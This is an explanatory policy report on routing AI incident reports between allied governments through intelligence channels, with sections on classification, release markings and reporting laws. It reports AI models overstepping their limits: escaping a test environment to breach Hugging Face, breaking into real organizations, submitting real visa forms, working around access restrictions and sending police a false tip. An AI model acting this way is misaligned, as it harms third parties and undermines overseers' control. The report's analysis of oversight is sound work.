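# Could allied intelligence channels carry reports of dangerous AI model behavior between governments?

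## Who shares intelligence with whom, and what an AI incident report contains

An intelligence-sharing arrangement is a written or unwritten understanding between governments under which their intelligence services exchange secret information. The services may trade finished assessments or the raw material behind them, and some also run joint operations. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts. Byman found frustration with these arrangements about as common as praise.

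Allies use intelligence channels to warn one another about terrorists, spies and foreign armies. In 2026 they gained a new subject for warnings when developers disclosed that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, had broken into real organizations' computer systems during tests. Could the same channels carry AI incident reports? Such a report describes a model that acted dangerously, nearly did so, or showed a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm if someone used it.

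Few countries have a purpose-built alternative to intelligence channels. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Beijing-based international body, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses are events that did little or no harm but revealed a failure that could do much more. The report also listed cross-border exchange of risk information among the most evident gaps. The assessment used only public information, so it would have missed any secret arrangements. The intelligence alliances already have vetted staff, secure networks and decades of experience sharing intelligence, but governments did not build them to carry reports of AI incidents.

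### The alliances

The closest of them is the Five Eyes, whose members are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The BBC's *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact* traces it to wartime meetings at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where American visitors arrived in February 1941, before their country had entered the war. In March 1946 the two governments signed what is now the UKUSA agreement on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications). *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), a release from the US National Security Agency, dates Canada's entry to 1948 and that of Australia and New Zealand to 1956, and describes the agreement as still the foundation of British-American cooperation on signals intelligence. The agreement was so secret that, according to *Intelligence partnerships*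 (2022), a history by the Australian Signals Directorate, no Australian prime minister saw it until Gough Whitlam insisted on seeing it in 1973.

The UKUSA agreement lists what the partners exchange about foreign communications, including intercepted traffic, the results of codebreaking, translations, and information about communications equipment and practices. They share this material by default, and one partner may withhold something only if the other agrees. An American company's account of its own model's misbehavior is not about foreign communications, so the default does not obviously cover it. The partners could still share such an account, and Byman notes that they also exchange assessments and have common terms and procedures for classifying information.

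NATO is larger and looser. It has some surveillance aircraft of its own but depends heavily on what its 32 members' national services choose to contribute, as its secretary general acknowledged at a meeting of the heads of those services in Brussels (NATO, 2025). Since 2017 a joint division at headquarters has combined civilian and military intelligence. The division's security office develops the standards for protecting classified information and checks that members comply (NATO, 2017). NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* acknowledges that security, procedure and technology sometimes make it hard for allies to share. Sharing is also harder in large groups, where Byman reports that the fear of a leak tends to produce broad reports without much detail, because everyone writes for the least trusted member.

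For that reason most services prefer bilateral liaison, in which two countries deal directly with each other. South Korea, for example, receives signals intelligence it lacks from the United States and provides reports from human sources in exchange. A warning that detailed a dangerous technique would probably travel this way, or within the Five Eyes, long before anyone shared it with 32 governments.

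### Spy agencies, cyber agencies and AI security institutes

Particular agencies share the intelligence, and the people best able to use an AI incident report often work outside them. The UKUSA partners are five signals-intelligence agencies: the NSA, Britain's GCHQ, the Australian Signals Directorate, Canada's Communications Security Establishment and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau. They mainly collect secrets abroad, but they also help protect their own governments' networks.

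Cyber agencies defend a whole country's computer systems. They publish warnings, help organizations that hackers have attacked and talk to companies every day, mostly about unclassified matters. In four of the five countries, the main cyber agency is part of the signals agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security, while the NSA is in a different department.

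An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually by agreement with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Department of Commerce. Neither is an intelligence service. If the NSA sent GCHQ a report about a model, GCHQ could easily share it with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. But GCHQ would have to send the report to another department to reach the testers who might reproduce the finding, and staff there would need the right clearances and somewhere secure to read it.

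### What classification does

Classifying a document restricts, by law or official rule, who may see it. Governments grade documents by how much damage disclosure could do. The United States uses the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance for its level and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular document.

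How an agency learned a fact is often more secret than the fact itself. A careless sentence in a report could reveal the agency's "sources and methods", such as an informant, a tapped cable or a broken code. According to Byman, American officials tend to mark documents NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) even when no very sensitive source or method is at stake, because they risk harsh penalties for sharing too much but seldom for sharing too little.

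In AI incident reports, the equivalent of intelligence "sources and methods" includes the method a tester used to draw a dangerous ability out of a model. When an espionage method leaks, the target changes its codes and the agency loses its access, whereas a leaked testing method may let any reader with access to a similar model draw out the same ability. Governments may therefore most need to protect the same details that an allied tester most needs to check the claim.

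### Five kinds of AI incident report

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must already have happened, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found when they compared those in use for *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The European Union's AI Act and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, require actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes events in which a system nearly caused harm. The broader definition is better for warnings between governments, because a warning is much less useful after the harm has happened. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that other security-critical sectors already count near misses and precursors as incidents.

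There is more agreement on what an incident report should contain. The reporting schemes that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed all cover the timeline, the system involved, the likely cause and the impact. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* divides such information into 29 criteria. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) insist on the exact version of the model and of the system around it. Investigators cannot reconstruct an incident without this information, and developers replace versions often.

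Beyond these basics, what a report should contain depends on its kind.

| Kind of report | Who usually has the facts first | What a recipient needs | What is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability found in testing | The developer or an outside tester | What the model can do, how reliably, who has access to it, how to defend against it | Instructions for repeating the result; flaws that nobody has repaired |
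| Misbehavior in testing or use | The developer, sometimes an outside tester | The model's task and permissions, what it did, whom it affected | Victims' names and the weaknesses in their systems |
| Misuse by a hostile group | The developer | Accounts, techniques, targets | Users' data; live investigations; intelligence about who the group is |
| Theft of a model | The developer | Which model, when and how it went, what it can do | The gap in security; the hunt for the thief |
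| Intelligence about a foreign country's model | An intelligence agency | What the model can do, who controls it, how sure the agency is | How the agency knows |

A real case can fit in more than one row. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape was misbehavior, and the ability to find and exploit such a flaw was a dangerous capability. A government might want to share news of the escape widely while telling almost no one the details of the capability.

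The disclosure prompted Anthropic, another leading developer, to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents of its Claude models breaking into the systems of real organizations. Claude had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had made that false. The two victims that the company managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A developer can therefore hold the records of an incident for seven months without knowing it, and until it finds them, governments have no report to share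 through any channel.

Sometimes a government is the first to find dangerous model behavior. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on, when the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own report on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. In a case like this, the British government could tell its allies without waiting for an American company to report the incident.

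The secret part of a misbehavior report may be small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) publicly described how Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around access restrictions. An ally could have learned most of what mattered from this account on the company's website. Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organizations, some of which were US government agencies, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

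Reports of misuse by a hostile group are the closest to what intelligence services already exchange. The developer can see the group's accounts and what its members asked the model to do, but can see little of the damage outside its own systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies this limit for several kinds of incident. An intelligence agency may be watching the same group, and each would have information the other lacks, so this kind of report gains more than most from passing through an agency before it goes abroad. The paper also tests criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and a case of state-sponsored espionage with AI help met the conditions for immediate escalation.

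Those conditions also cover the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model out of the developer's sight and remove its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such a theft before any harm follows, along with cases in which a model helps to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or in which a developer loses control of a model. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox. Under California's narrower law on frontier models, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Near misses can justify an alert to other countries under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, but not a joint response.

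Reports about a foreign country's model differ from all of these. The schemes that Sidhu and colleagues surveyed mostly rely on whoever develops or deploys a system to monitor it, and a developer in a rival state has no reason to inform the Five Eyes. Intelligence agencies have to collect the facts themselves, as they do for missiles or submarines, and the existing channels are well suited to sharing what they collect. If the foreign developer has published the model's weights, however, an AI security institute can download and test the model without relying on a secret source.

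In the other four kinds, a company usually has the facts, and an alliance of intelligence agencies can share only what one of its members has obtained.

### The steps from company to ally

Suppose an American developer finds in testing that an unreleased model can take over a common type of industrial control system, and that a British official could protect the plants that use it. The first step is intake, in which a US government office receives the report from the company, whether the law requires the company to send it or the company volunteers it. Someone then decides whether the report is classified and at what level. For release, an authorized official approves giving the report to Britain, and a releasability marking on the document records which countries may have it. Sanitization removes details that would expose secrets or let a reader repeat the attack, and it often comes before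 release because officials may approve only the shortened version. Transmission requires a network that both sides can use, and the British recipient normally may not pass the report on without American consent. The last step is action, which requires that the report reach someone who can warn the plants' operators and still contain enough detail for them to know what to fix.

Intelligence about a foreign model skips intake, because the agency that collected it is already inside the system.

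## How a report first reaches a government

Allies can share most AI incident reports only after a company informs one of their governments, and in late 2026 companies usually do so voluntarily. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after a model breaks out of its limits. But California and the European Union require some reports, and the White House has begun to demand them too.

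### Noticing the incident

A duty to report an incident helps only once someone at the company has noticed it. The unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how long that can take. Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one application in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic told the department on 8 October.

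In July an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip. Anthropic then took at most about two weeks to tell the police, so they would have found out only days sooner under a law requiring companies to report within 24 hours of discovery.

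The harm was slight. The State Department processed none of the applications, and an official there said nobody had compromised its systems. Both authorities had received the model's submissions at the time, apparently without realizing that a model had sent them.

Other incidents have become public outside the official reporting systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent cases from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies that AI agents had broken into. Several jurisdictions already required reports by then. A victim in Britain might therefore alert the British government before the American developer tells the US government.

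### Sharing, reporting and responding

A company that notices dangerous model behavior can pass on what it knows through information sharing or incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuing exchange to which all sides contribute, generally before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The forum warns that requiring reports does not by itself give a government the ability to respond.

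The forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions would bury serious reports among trivial ones, and that companies would share less if a candid conversation could trigger a legal duty. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. But Hoefer also raises the concern about candor, pointing out that an honest account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

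Six competing companies could share a warning through the forum without any government's intelligence agency learning of it. Under an agreement of March 2025, the forum's members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use it only for safety and security. In May 2026 the exchange still included only member companies, and the forum was exploring whether to include governments.

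### Voluntary routes in the United States

Some arrangements let the US government examine a model before anything has gone wrong. The consultancy EY notes that on 5 May 2026 the administration announced voluntary agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several leading developers. The agreements give the center access to new models before release, so its testers can find dangerous capabilities themselves, including ones the developer missed.

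President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order does not require anyone to report incidents, and it bars the government from using these provisions to require a license for new models.

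It also provides for a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies and companies find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. This could split a report. If a model discovers a hundred flaws in widely used software, the flaws might go to the clearinghouse while the news that a model can find them goes to the NSA.

It is unclear whether the NSA could tell GCHQ what it had learned from such access. The order does not mention allies, and it makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The details are presumably in the voluntary framework that leading developers accepted at the White House in August, but the administration kept it from the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to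 publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has agreed to let its information go abroad. Whether the NSA could share the information also depends on whether the government can classify a company's information.

The best-known commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has little to do with incident reports. Six companies signed it on 29 September, and the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

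*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since agreed to. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these commitments obliges a company to tell the government about an incident. The monitoring teams might still help if they find incidents within days, rather than the months Anthropic took, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

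The demand for reports came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. On 9 October, after hearing from Anthropic, its leaders said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The leaders cited no statute, and Curi and colleagues noted that they did not make clear how they would enforce the demand or penalize a company that ignored it. The leaders also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public. If companies are, allies can read about many incidents without help from an intelligence service.

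A week later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, gave more precise definitions. NIST is the standards agency that houses the US AI institute, and CISA is the civilian cyber agency. One of the paper's ten voluntary practices is to notify the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions directed by an attacker do not count. According to Hoefer, an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the guidance also provides channels for reporting near misses to the three agencies.

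### Duties under California and EU law

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable public authority within 24 hours. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The list does not include foreign governments, so a report would normally have to go through the federal government to reach the British government.

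The threshold is high enough to exclude the most prominent case of 2026. According to GovAI, California officials said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet it. OpenAI did, however, notify EU authorities of the breach.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers may sign the accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. GovAI objects that the EU system does not require an independent investigation, so the authorities may have to rely on the company's account alone.

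The Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have suitable confidentiality arrangements with them. This is the clearest legal permission to send a company's report abroad, but it applies between regulators, and the AI Office is not part of the Five Eyes or NATO.

| Route | What triggers it | Deadline | First recipient | May the recipient tell a foreign government? |
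|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements, May 2026 | A new model | Before release | The AI institute at NIST | Depends on each agreement |
| US executive order, June 2026 | A developer offers a highly capable model | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get it | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify | The order does not address it; the framework's terms are confidential |
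| White House accord, September 2026 | No incident trigger | 31 December and 31 January, for internal measures | None | There is no report to pass on |
| Task force's demand, October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's model | "Immediately" | The task force | Not addressed |
| Federal guidance, October 2026 | A control incident or near miss | None that binds | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Ordinary federal rules apply |
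| California's SB 53 | Mostly confirmed harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Not listed; the federal government is |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident, in most cases with confirmed harm | Two to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | Yes, to regulators under confidentiality arrangements |

Suppose again that a developer finds in testing that its unreleased model can take over industrial control systems. Nobody has been harmed, so neither California's nor the EU's duty to report incidents applies. The testers told the model to try, so the finding is not a control incident either. It could still appear in more routine documents. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and signatories of the EU code give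 the AI Office a safety report on each new model. If someone needed the warning within days, the company would have to use one of the voluntary American routes or call an official it knows. Two developers chose to tell the US government first about the encryption weaknesses made public in December 2026.

### Why waiting for harm misses warnings

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a set of triggers would pick out the incidents that need an international response. Their framework applies eight criteria in order:

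1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the incident fall in a domain that the rules exclude?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, it escalates at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
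6. Does containing it require coordination between countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure elsewhere?

After an incident is assessed against the criteria, governments coordinate a response ("escalate"), share information or offer support ("alert"), or take no international action ("discard").

The researchers applied this to ten incidents, and five escalated. In one, a group linked to China used Claude for espionage against infrastructure in several countries. The others were the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian-linked network that planted false stories for AI models to learn from. Two incidents produced alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in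 under three minutes. In the other, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The framework discarded the remaining three cases. In one, an alleged ricin plot in India, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In another, a school shooting, OpenAI had allegedly failed to alert the authorities to a user's violent conversations, but its AI had not caused the attack. Discarding a case means only that it needs no international response as an AI incident. Counterterrorism services warned one another about such plots before chatbots existed, and they could still do so.

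The third discarded case concerned AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to choose targets. Gomez and colleagues do not propose a military exclusion, but their framework defers to the exclusions in existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Intelligence allies have obvious reasons to discuss such systems, but they will not get the facts through the reporting laws.

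The deepfakes show why the fourth criterion matters. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour. No single image would have been severe enough to escalate, but they were when assessed together. SB 53 has no provision for assessing incidents together.

The paper's most useful argument for intelligence sharing is that laws requiring confirmed harm can delay or prevent warnings. Because a developer sees little of the damage outside its own systems, it may never learn that a theft of weights or help with a weapon has crossed the legal threshold. If it does learn, it is too late for a warning. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and its effects. They found only one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm.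 It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting thefts of weights narrows this gap for companies that sign the code.

As the paper recommends, the federal guidance of October 2026 has a trigger that does not require a victim: a control incident. But the guidance is voluntary, and Gomez and colleagues note that the developers who can see most dangers early also have the least incentive to report them. Their own test covered only ten incidents, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The framework also concerns models in real use, so it offers little help with dangerous capabilities that developers discover in the laboratory.

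### A proposed duty to report within 24 hours

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes an American law that would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. The case would be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm.

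The developer would have to notify a government agency at once, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency effort to contain it. Afterwards it could examine the model to find the cause and require all relevant developers, including those that had not had an incident, to improve their safeguards. Ortega bases these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

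This definition would catch a newly discovered hacking ability even if nobody had used it. But if a developer's case made few specific claims, it would produce few incidents. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it would exclude the unreleased model that can take over industrial control systems. Ortega suggests that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally.

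The Frontier Model Forum cautions that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. That is a good reason to ask for less in the first notice. An official who has to protect a power station needs to know quickly what the model can do, but can wait longer for an explanation of the cause.

Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime, as Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, but no federal law established one as of early December 2026.

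### Who would own the report in Washington

The AI institute at NIST was the early favorite to receive reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub there, partly because NIST works closely with companies and does not regulate them. The hub's staff would have shared credible threats with the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense. According to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the administration's AI Action Plan later gave NIST, including the institute, the lead in bringing AI into incident response standards and frameworks. But NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, still lists sharing incident information as future work. The institute has testing agreements and technical staff, but no evident mandate to collect every company's reports.

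The NSA has a narrower mandate and better connections abroad. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and its AI security center helped write the October guidance. It also exchanges intelligence with GCHQ every day, so it already has a British partner and a secure connection, but it needs approval to release a report to Britain.

The task force has the strongest claim to the reports, because it has told companies to send them. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design the reporting process. The process is meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting also began a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling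 how the government should handle AI. Clayton's other job, as director of national intelligence, is useful here because it includes overseeing American agencies' relations with foreign intelligence services.

Two things could weaken the task force as a recipient. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) says the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", so its authority over reports may not last. Its leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that takes companies to court. Croxton and colleagues favored NIST because it does not enforce rules, and a company's lawyers may restrict what engineers write to a body that includes an enforcer.

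Until Michael's process is ready, a company with an urgent report has to choose among these offices. People at the task force and the NSA already deal with foreign intelligence services. The testers at NIST may understand the problem best, but they would have to persuade another agency to take the report abroad.

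## Classifying a report and approving its release to allies

Suppose the NSA has received the report on the unreleased model that can take over industrial control systems. Before the agency can send it to GCHQ, officials have to decide whether any of it is classified and, if so, whether Britain may have it. Most frontier developers are American, so American rules usually govern both decisions.

### Can the government classify a company's report?

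The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama issued, allows classification only if all of these conditions hold:

- An official with written authority to classify new information makes the decision.
- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information concerns one of eight listed subjects, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.
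- The official expects that a leak would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Officials who significantly doubt the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. The order is still in force. *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*, from ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification, cited it in August 2026 as the source of the rules. ISOO's notices through early November 2026 list no amendment to these conditions.

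The report on industrial control systems would easily meet most of the conditions. It concerns weaknesses in infrastructure, and an official could describe the damage if a hostile government learned how the attack works. Government control is the difficult condition. The developer built the model, ran the test and wrote up the result, so the order doesn't cover the finding in the developer's own files. Once the developer sends the NSA a copy, the agency can probably classify that copy, though the order never defines "control". The agency can also classify its own tests and analysis because it produced them. The results of the classified hacking benchmarks under the executive order of June 2026 belong to the government for the same reason.

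A government contractor or grantee that creates information it believes needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This duty could matter if a model misbehaved during work for the Pentagon, but is less likely to matter for a commercial test that no agency commissioned.

Nuclear weapons information is an exception to the requirement of government control. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90* explains that under the Atomic Energy Act, only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as "Restricted Data", the category for nuclear weapons secrets. The department must publish a notice of the classification without revealing the details. If a model produced a workable nuclear weapon design in a company's laboratory, the government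 could classify the company's record of it. Sharing that record with an ally would require a special agreement for nuclear cooperation, which Britain has had since 1958.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support classifying dangerous AI research and treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. But they conclude that agencies would need a new law from Congress, and that courts would treat the scheme as a "classic prior restraint", a ban imposed before the speech occurs. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Instructions for disabling power stations might meet that test, but a general account of how a model evaded its controls probably would not.

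The 2009 order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person, organization or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted embarrassed both the company and the State Department, but that would not justify classification. A flaw in the department's website that attackers could exploit might justify it.

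The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security. That bar would often cover research into why models work around restrictions, but not a method for drawing out a model's hacking ability. But officials can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. For example, if an NSA analyst compared ten companies' public incident reports and found the same weakness in all ten, the resulting document could be classified.

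### What the company could tell Britain directly

If the NSA classifies only its own copy and assessment, the developer can still report its original finding to the British government without breaking the 2009 order. The order penalizes government staff, contractors, licensees and grantees who disclose properly classified information. A developer with federal contracts counts as a contractor, but what it learned from its own commercial test is not classified.

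The difficulty begins when the government shares its results with the developer, as the June 2026 order allows. Suppose the developer found that its model could take over one make of controller, and the NSA then found that the same attack worked on four others. The developer's engineers could tell London about the first make but not the other four. After weeks of joint work, they might struggle to show which facts they had known before it began, so a cautious lawyer would tell them to ask the NSA before telling London anything.

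Other rules could also stop reports from reaching allies. Export controls cover some technical information as well as goods. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, listed secrecy orders and screening before publication among other ways the government could control AI research. Nondisclosure terms in the unpublished voluntary framework might also bind developers.

Developers also have reasons to stay on good terms with the NSA. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that compared the agency's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". According to Axios, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company waiting for such a decision may not want to surprise the agency by briefing a foreign government.

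Even so, companies can speak about their own discoveries after reporting them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two developers publicly confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses behind an NSA warning, but withheld their methods. A developer that can tell the public that a discovery exists can presumably tell an ally too, but the ally may need the details that the developer is withholding.

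A developer that went to the UK AI Security Institute would find simpler rules. British policy covers all information the government handles, including what it receives from outside, so no one has to decide first whether the government owns it. All of it is graded at least Official, the lowest grade. Most work at this grade needs no special clearance, so the institute's testers could start on an Official report at once. Britain reserves Secret and Top Secret for information whose exposure would do much more damage, and details of a working attack on power stations would probably qualify for one of them.

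The United States can classify information more easily if it comes from the British government. Information that a foreign government supplies in confidence is one of the eight subjects that the 2009 order allows officials to classify, and they must presume that leaking it would damage national security. A British report on an American model could therefore be classified in the United States even if the developer's own account of the same test was not.

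### When a report counts as intelligence

The rules for sending a classified report abroad depend on the kind of information it contains, and classification alone does not make a report intelligence. *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, Directive 403 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), governs how the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, release classified intelligence abroad. Classified military information has a separate policy, and Restricted Data falls under the nuclear rules.

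The directive does not cover the AI institute at NIST, which could forward a developer's unclassified report to its British counterpart without this approval, subject to any confidentiality it had promised the developer. If the NSA put the same facts into a classified intelligence report, the directive would apply in full. A company that wants an ally to know quickly may therefore do better to report to the institute first, as long as the details are safe to send without an intelligence agency's protection.

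ODNI published these rules more than a decade ago and may have changed them since. ODNI's archived page *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists Directive 403 but carries a notice that all such policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction".

### Markings that show who may receive a report

An American intelligence report carries markings in addition to its classification level. ODNI's *Classification Management and Control Markings System* (2013), or Directive 710, requires agencies to put a foreign release marking on every finished classified analysis they distribute. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* defines the markings, and a companion guide with the same title covers originator control, the last marking in this table.

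| Marking | Meaning | Effect on a British recipient |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | Not releasable to foreign nationals | Gets nothing, in any form, unless the agency that produced the report consents |
| REL TO USA, GBR | Releasable to the listed countries | May keep a copy |
| RELIDO | The originating agency leaves the decision to a disclosure official | Gets the report if that official approves |
| DISPLAY ONLY | The listed countries may see it but not keep it | May read it or hear a briefing, but takes no copy away |
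| ORCON | The originating agency controls further distribution | Needs permission to pass it on, even if the report also carries REL TO |

Releasing a report as DISPLAY ONLY might be enough for a minister deciding whether to be concerned, but it would be nearly useless to a tester who needed the exact inputs to repeat an experiment.

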